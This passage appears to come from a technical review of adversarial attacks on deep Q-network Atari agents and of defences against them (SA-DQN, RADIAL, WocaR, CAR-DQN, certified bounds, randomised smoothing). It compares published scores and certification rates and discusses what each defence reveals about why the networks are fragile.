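A different group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), later tried two of these changes in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested DP-DQN with a one-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift on Freeway, where the score is the number of successful road crossings. DP-DQN is a defended agent that estimates the true picture using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

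| Change | Score | Decisions changed | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.0018 |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.1669 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.0351 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.0741 |

The rotation and the shift changed six to eight times as many decisions as PGD, which supports Korkmaz's view that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't extend to simple geometric ones. But most of the changed decisions did little harm, and the agent kept most of its score. By the same LPIPS measure, the rotation was also about 20 times further from the original picture than the one-level PGD attack, and the shift about 40 times. So whether such changes count as less noticeable than an attack depends heavily on the attack. Sun and colleagues argue that when pictures are altered in these ways, either a defence based on a diffusion model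 can clean them up or people can notice the changes.

This is a partial replication at best. The Freeway scores are for one defended agent, with no comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained agents, so the claim that ordinary agents cope better with natural changes still rests on Korkmaz's own experiments. Her 2024 workshop paper repeats that claim in stronger terms, based on the same results.

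### Does a sensitive direction cause the failures?

If changing a pixel and running the same network again changes the greedy action, the pixel caused the change, given the rest of the picture. The cause of a difference between two kinds of agent is less certain, because two networks trained by the same method can also differ, as Tretschk and colleagues' Pong agents did. Averaging over ten games doesn't measure that variation, so a comparison of training methods needs several separately trained networks of each kind.

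The link between a sensitive direction and a lost game is so far only a correlation. One could test whether it is causal by removing the component along the principal direction from every observation and then attacking the agent again. If the agent still played normally and resisted the new attack, the direction would have been an important cause of its failures. If the attack still succeeded using the remaining 28,223 dimensions, the weakness would lie in the sum of many small sensitivities, as the linear calculation suggests.

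## Trials of defences and what they show about the cause

Testing a defence can also provide evidence about why the network is fragile. A defence changes how the network learns or what input reaches it, and if the fragility disappears, that change is a clue to the cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a defence can fix a problem that its absence didn't cause, as salt does when it melts ice on a road. The evidence is strongest when a defence changes only one thing, but most of the defences below change two or three.

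### Putting altered frames into the training data

The simplest defence is to let the agent learn from altered frames. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQNs on Breakout and Pong until their scores had nearly stopped rising, then began altering each observation with a fixed probability. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, to push the network away from its greedy action. (*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the alterations as maximising the Bellman error, but the original paper describes an attack on the choice of action.)

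With a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. With a probability of 0.8 or 1, they did not recover during the experiment. The recovered agents played almost as well as before on normal screens, and better than an ordinary agent when FGSM altered every frame.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay buffer holds enough altered frames. That could explain the delay, but not why agents that saw more altered frames never recovered. Corrupted training targets may have prevented their recovery. When each frame has a 0.8 probability of being altered, most updates move the value estimates toward a target computed from a misleading frame.

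Zhang and colleagues tried the same defence on four games, altering half of the frames during training, and found that it gave almost no protection. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the agent lost every point in Pong and scored 0 in Freeway, 9.4 in Bank Heist and 14 in Road Runner. The agents also played worse on normal screens, scoring 10.1 instead of 21 in Pong.

The size of the perturbations can't explain the disagreement, because 0.004 and 1/255 are almost equal. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier method raised the score on Pong under attack from −21 to −5, which is an improvement but still a loss. The test attacks also differed. A network trained against single-step FGSM can learn to make its gradient misleading at the unaltered picture, which defeats FGSM but not an attack that recomputes the gradient ten times. A share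 of one half also lies between the 0.4 at which agents recovered and the 0.8 at which they did not. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Another weakness of both versions is that they compute each perturbation when the agent sees the frame, then store the result. The weights may change thousands of times before the frame is used for training, so the network trains on images that would have misled an earlier version of it. Later defences search for harmful changes at every update, using the current weights, and compute the target from the unaltered next observation.

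### Four ways to write the loss

SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual loss. If a is the greedy action on the unaltered observation s, the penalty is

max( max_ŝ max_{b≠a} [ Q(ŝ,b) − Q(ŝ,a) ], −c )

The inner part finds the altered picture ŝ on which the value of some other action b is highest relative to that of a. If a's value is still 0.3 higher there and c is 1, the penalty is −0.3, and training can lower it by widening the gap to 1. The program multiplies the penalty by a constant between 0.005 and 0.02 before adding it to the loss. The penalty trains the network to keep the same top action when the picture is altered, even if that action is wrong.

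*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* starts from the observation that some swaps are harmless. Its method, RADIAL, calculates a lowest and a highest possible Q-value for each action under any allowed change. If the agent took action a, and d is the amount by which Q(s,a) exceeds Q(s,b), or zero if it doesn't, then action b adds

d × max( 0, highest Q(b) − lowest Q(a) + d/2 )

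Suppose "up" is worth 0.7 and can fall to 0.6. "Down" is worth 0.6 and can rise to 0.7, so it adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. A third action is worth −0.9 and can rise to 0.1, still below the lowest value for "up". It adds 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, 32 times as much as "down", because choosing it would be a far worse mistake.

WocaR, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, looks further ahead. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method estimates a worst-case value and combines it with the usual target. A worst-case value W obeys an equation like the one for the strongest adversary:

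W(s,a) = E[ r + γ min_b W(s′,b) ]

Here b ranges only over the actions that an allowed picture could make the agent choose. If an attacker can only replace an action worth 0.9 with one worth 0.84, the minimum falls only to 0.84. If the attacker can also trigger a third action worth −0.5, the minimum drops to −0.5, and the earlier decisions that lead to this state receive lower values too.

CAR-DQN, whose loss is derived in an earlier section, has no separate penalty. It trains the network so that the taken action's value on the worst altered picture matches the target from the true state. Unlike SA-DQN and RADIAL, which push the values of different actions apart, CAR-DQN has no term for the gap between them.

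### How to prove that one decision is safe

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a particular decision.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, the range calculation that CAR-DQN can use in training. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1. Its lowest possible total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the outputs. If the resulting bounds rule out any other action's Q-value exceeding the greedy action's, this proves the decision safe. The action certification rate is the share of an agent's decisions during test games for which the proof succeeds.

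The proof can fail even when a decision is safe. Suppose two hidden units both equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the greedy action's lead is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The lead is always 0.1. But the interval method bounds each unit separately, so it pairs the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second and gives −0.1 as the lowest possible lead. This slack accumulates over several layers. Tighter methods exist, but they take longer.

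If every decision in a game is proven to stay the same under attack, the score is also proven to stay the same, because the game unfolds exactly as it would without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues achieved this on Pong, though only for the starting positions they tested. If some decisions remain uncertified, a proof about the score has to cover every action the attacker might cause. With 100 uncertified decisions and two possible actions at each, that means 2¹⁰⁰ games, more than 10³⁰.

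As with SortRL, a certified action can still be a bad one. A network that always chose the same action would have a 100% certification rate even if it played badly.

### The four games

Li and colleagues compared the methods on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. They proposed CAR-DQN and had to write their own version of WocaR, so the comparison isn't neutral. All the defended agents started from the same ordinary network and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

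SA-DQN and CAR-DQN each appear twice in the table because each can use either PGD or output bounds to search for the worst altered picture. Each cell gives the score without an attack, the score under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, and the action certification rate. RADIAL's results for Freeway and Road Runner come from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, and the last row's results for those two games come from a separate experiment by Li and colleagues.

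| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 (0%) | 33.9 → 0.0 (0%) | 1,317 → 22 (0%) | 41,492 → 0 (0%) |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 (0%) | 33.6 → 23.4 (25%) | 1,249 → 966 (0%) | 33,380 → 20,482 (0%) |
| CAR-DQN, PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 (0%) | 34.0 → 33.7 (0%) | 1,307 → 1,243 (0%) | 49,700 → 43,286 (0%) |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0 → 21.0 (100%) | 30.0 → 30.0 (100%) | 1,236 → 1,232 (99.1%) | 46,372 → 44,960 (81.9%) |
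| RADIAL, bounds | 21.0 → 21.0 (89.8%) | 33.2 → 33.4 (99.8%) | 1,342 → 1,342 (98.2%) | 44,495 → 44,445 (99.4%) |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 21.0 → 21.0 (98.6%) | 33.3 → 33.2 (98.1%) | 1,350 → 1,348 (97.4%) | 49,500 → 48,230 (94.7%) |

WocaR scored 21.0 on Pong with or without the attack, with 97.9 per cent of its decisions certified. On Bank Heist, its score fell from 1,315 to 1,312 under the attack, with 98.7 per cent of its decisions certified.

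In the second row, SA-DQN trained with PGD won every point of Pong under attack, yet the bounds certified none of its decisions. The bounds are tight on networks trained with them but not on networks trained with PGD. A certification rate of zero therefore doesn't show on its own whether the agent is fragile or the method of proof is too crude for it.

The methods that use bounds are hard to tell apart. CAR-DQN leads SA-DQN on Road Runner by about 3,000 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors. SA-DQN has perfect certification on Freeway but loses nearly four crossings in exchange.

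With PGD, the choice of loss matters. When Li and colleagues gave CAR-DQN the same settings as SA-DQN, CAR-DQN scored more than twice as high under attack on Road Runner. It also did better on Freeway and Bank Heist.

### When the attack score and the proof disagree

The certification rate reported for the same method can differ between papers. For SA-DQN on Road Runner, trained with bounds and tested at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues report 47.5 per cent, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* reports 60.2 per cent, and Li and colleagues report 81.9 per cent. The training also differed, since the original agents learned from scratch over 6 million steps.

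The rate also doesn't measure how much the uncertified decisions matter. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* therefore proposes another measure, Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, the program uses the output bounds to list every action an attacker might be able to cause, then makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. This takes one game instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In a small test on Freeway, it usually gave the same result as an exhaustive search through all the possible action sequences, but it overestimated the worst-case reward in a few episodes.

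On Road Runner, RADIAL scored 45,770 points by this measure and SA-DQN scored 0, although SA-DQN had scored 44,300 under PGD. SA-DQN's true worst score could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300, because PGD may have missed the most damaging changes and the bounds may have included actions that no real picture could trigger. A high score under one attack may therefore not show how well a defence withstands the most damaging changes.

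The measure uses the network's own Q-values to choose the worst action. If a defended network ranks its rejected actions badly, as Korkmaz's forced-action tests suggest SA-DQN does, the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the most harmful.

PGD has a related weakness. It tries only to change the agent's action, and the new action is sometimes better, so some defended agents on Freeway scored slightly higher under attack than without it. Zhang and colleagues checked their bound-trained agents with 50 steps of PGD instead of ten and found no further loss. More steps make the search more thorough, but they don't let the attacker plan ahead the way the director and actor in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* can.

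### Changes larger than one grey level

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* also tested agents against larger perturbations than they had trained for. The defended agents in the next table trained with a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives scores under PGD attacks at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Ordinary A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 / −21 / −20.9 | 21 / 21 / −19.8 | 21 / 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 / −17.9 |
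| Freeway | 0 / 0 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.1 / 27.7 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 29.1 | – |
| Bank Heist | 30 / 0 / 0 | 1,237 / 1,213 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,183 | 1,103 / 535 / 115 |
| Road Runner | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44,300 / 20,170 / 3,350 | 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 | 31,040 / 3,025 / 350 |

Robustness extended to input changes larger than those used in training, but it could end abruptly. SA-DQN had certificates for all its Pong decisions against pixel changes of up to one grey level, but it lost almost every point when the changes reached five. The certificates were correct but covered only the smaller changes.

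The last column is relevant to whether learning Q-values makes a network fragile. At one grey level, the undefended A3C agent kept about 90 per cent of its normal score on Road Runner, while the DQN scored nothing. Random choice of actions can't explain this difference, because the A3C agent took its most probable action during the tests.

The comparison is still confounded, because the A3C network used max-pooling layers and the DQN had none. These layers pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so they ignore many small changes. The researchers suggest that this design and the greater randomness of A3C's training both helped. The bounds also gave no guarantee of robustness for the undefended A3C agent, whose greedy worst-case score on Pong was −21. As with Zou and colleagues' reward-trained classifiers, PGD may have had trouble finding harmful changes that exist.

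### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. It adds random noise to each observation before the network sees it and works out how often each outcome occurs. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every input. If an outcome has probability p with the noise alone, and the attacker then shifts the picture by a distance δ in the 2-norm, the outcome still has a probability of at least

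Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The attacker's shift merely moves the centre of a cloud of noisy pictures. If the cloud is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so no outcome can change its probability by much. For p = 0.99 and a shift equal to σ, the outcome keeps a probability of at least 0.91. For a shift of 2σ, the figure is 0.63.

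*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) extended smoothing from single decisions to the total reward of an episode, so a guarantee can cover an outcome such as the agent winning by at least ten points. The guarantee in *Policy Smoothing* holds even when the attacker chooses each change after seeing how the game has gone. It assumes a limit on the total size of the attacker's changes over the episode, which makes it possible to bound the score without following every branch of the game.

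Applying the formula to Atari shows how much noise the guarantee requires. The DQNs in the four-game comparison saw a single 84-by-84 picture instead of four, or 7,056 inputs. Changing every input by one grey level is a shift of 84/255, or 0.33, in the 2-norm. Over 1,000 decisions, the shifts combine to 0.33 × √1,000, or about 10.4. To keep an outcome of probability 0.99 above one half, σ would have to be about 4.5, when the whole range from black to white is 1. No agent could play with that much noise, so the guarantee on total reward, though valid, is no use at any workable noise level against an attacker who may alter every frame by one grey level.

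Smoothing could still help to decide whether spikes or slopes cause the fragility. Averaging the Q-values over many noisy copies of a picture would almost erase the narrow spikes in the earlier example, because very few copies would land on any one spike. Averaging doesn't change a linear function, because its average over symmetric noise is its value at the centre. In the linear example with a gap of 0.099 and 28,224 equal gradients of 0.01, smoothing certifies a shift of 0.059 whatever the value of σ. An attack succeeds at that same shift, and a change of one grey level in every pixel is 11 times larger. So spikes would be the likelier cause if adding noise to an ordinary DQN, with no further training, made it robust at one grey level, and slopes would be likelier if it did not. The penalty for narrow gaps in *CAMP in the Odyssey* would be less necessary if noise alone were enough.

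### Defences that leave the Q-network alone

Some defences try to detect or undo the change to the input before the network acts on it. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) approximates the network's cost function near each observation by a quadratic and uses it to recognise altered inputs. AD³ and DP-DQN also try to detect or undo the change, and DP-DQN still played Freeway well at a budget of 15/255, three times the largest in the table above.

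These results are useful to someone who has to protect an agent, but they reveal little about why the agent was fragile, because the Q-network behind the filter can be as easy to mislead as it was without the filter. The results do show that, at least on Freeway, an altered frame carries enough information to recover good play. This fits the theory that small perturbations rarely hide the best action.

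Averaging the outputs of several networks would be more informative, because it leaves the gap roughly as it was and cancels the sensitivity they don't share. Suppose ten networks have gradients of equal length, and any two of them overlap by a tenth, as in the earlier transfer example. The averaged network's steepest slope in the 2-norm is then √((1 + 9 × 0.1)/10), or about 44 per cent of a single network's. An attacker would need a change only slightly more than twice as large. An undefended Pong DQN can fail at a change of a twentieth of a grey level, so an average of separately trained, undefended networks would need far less overlap than this to be safe against a change of one grey level.

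### What the successful defences have in common

Bound-trained SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN use the same convolutional design and screen images as an ordinary DQN, yet they all resist PGD attacks that change each pixel by at most one grey level. Thousands of inputs and nearly linear layers can therefore make a network fragile, but they don't always do so. SortRL achieved a similar result by building a limit on the slope into the network, so changing the training isn't the only defence.

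Narrow action gaps don't make fragility inevitable either. If they did, training only for accurate values should fail wherever the correct values are close together. CAR-DQN is trained this way, and bounds certified 98.6 per cent of its decisions on Pong. The comparison using PGD also supports this, since training CAR-DQN for correct values on altered frames protected the agent better than SA-DQN's penalty for small leads. However, Li and colleagues report scores and certificates but not action gaps, which CAR-DQN's training may have widened even though its loss doesn't explicitly reward wider gaps. Measuring the gap and the sum of absolute gradients before and after each kind of training would show how much of the improvement came from wider gaps and how much from smaller gradients.

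The successful training methods all use the current weights to search around every observation. This is what we would expect from the averaging argument, and it agrees with the norm experiment, where most of the benefit came from the search. Behzadan and Munir's method also used altered frames, but old ones, and one difference between the methods may be whether the perturbations are updated as the network changes.

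An older method, RS-DQN (Fischer and colleagues, 2019), separates learning the values from choosing the action by having one network learn Q-values while a second learns to copy its choices robustly. In the results that Zhang and colleagues quote, it scored 18.1 on Pong and 32.5 on Freeway under a four-step PGD attack. Its score of only 239 on Bank Heist without any attack weakens the support these results give to the idea that holding Q-values is the problem. The copying network also had its own robust training, so the results don't isolate the effect of the separation.

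### Beyond four easy games

The four games are a narrow sample. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* suggests that earlier researchers probably chose them because they are easy for Q-learning. None resembles Montezuma's Revenge, where one wrong move can undo a long plan. The comparison also omits Seaquest, where ordinary DQNs had an average gap of only 0.04. Seaquest would be a harder test of whether a network can be flat enough without wider gaps.

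The small budget matters as much, because the consistency assumption is most plausible when an attacker can change each pixel by only one grey level. These trials therefore can't show how much score an agent must give up once an attacker can hide something that matters. RADIAL's fall from 44,445 to 23,820 on Road Runner at five grey levels might reflect such a limit, or it might only reflect training at one grey level. Training the same method at five would distinguish these explanations, but it would not cover the shifts and rotations that ruined the performance of defended agents in Korkmaz's tests.

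The four games also don't test agents in new surroundings, because each agent plays the game it trained on. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* tested this with PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played the full range. On Fruitbot, an ordinary agent's score on the full range fell from 26.1 to 8.5 under an attack of five grey levels, while the RADIAL agent's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. On Jumper, the RADIAL agent also held up under attack, but without an attack it scored 6.6 on the training levels, compared with 8.7 for the ordinary agent.
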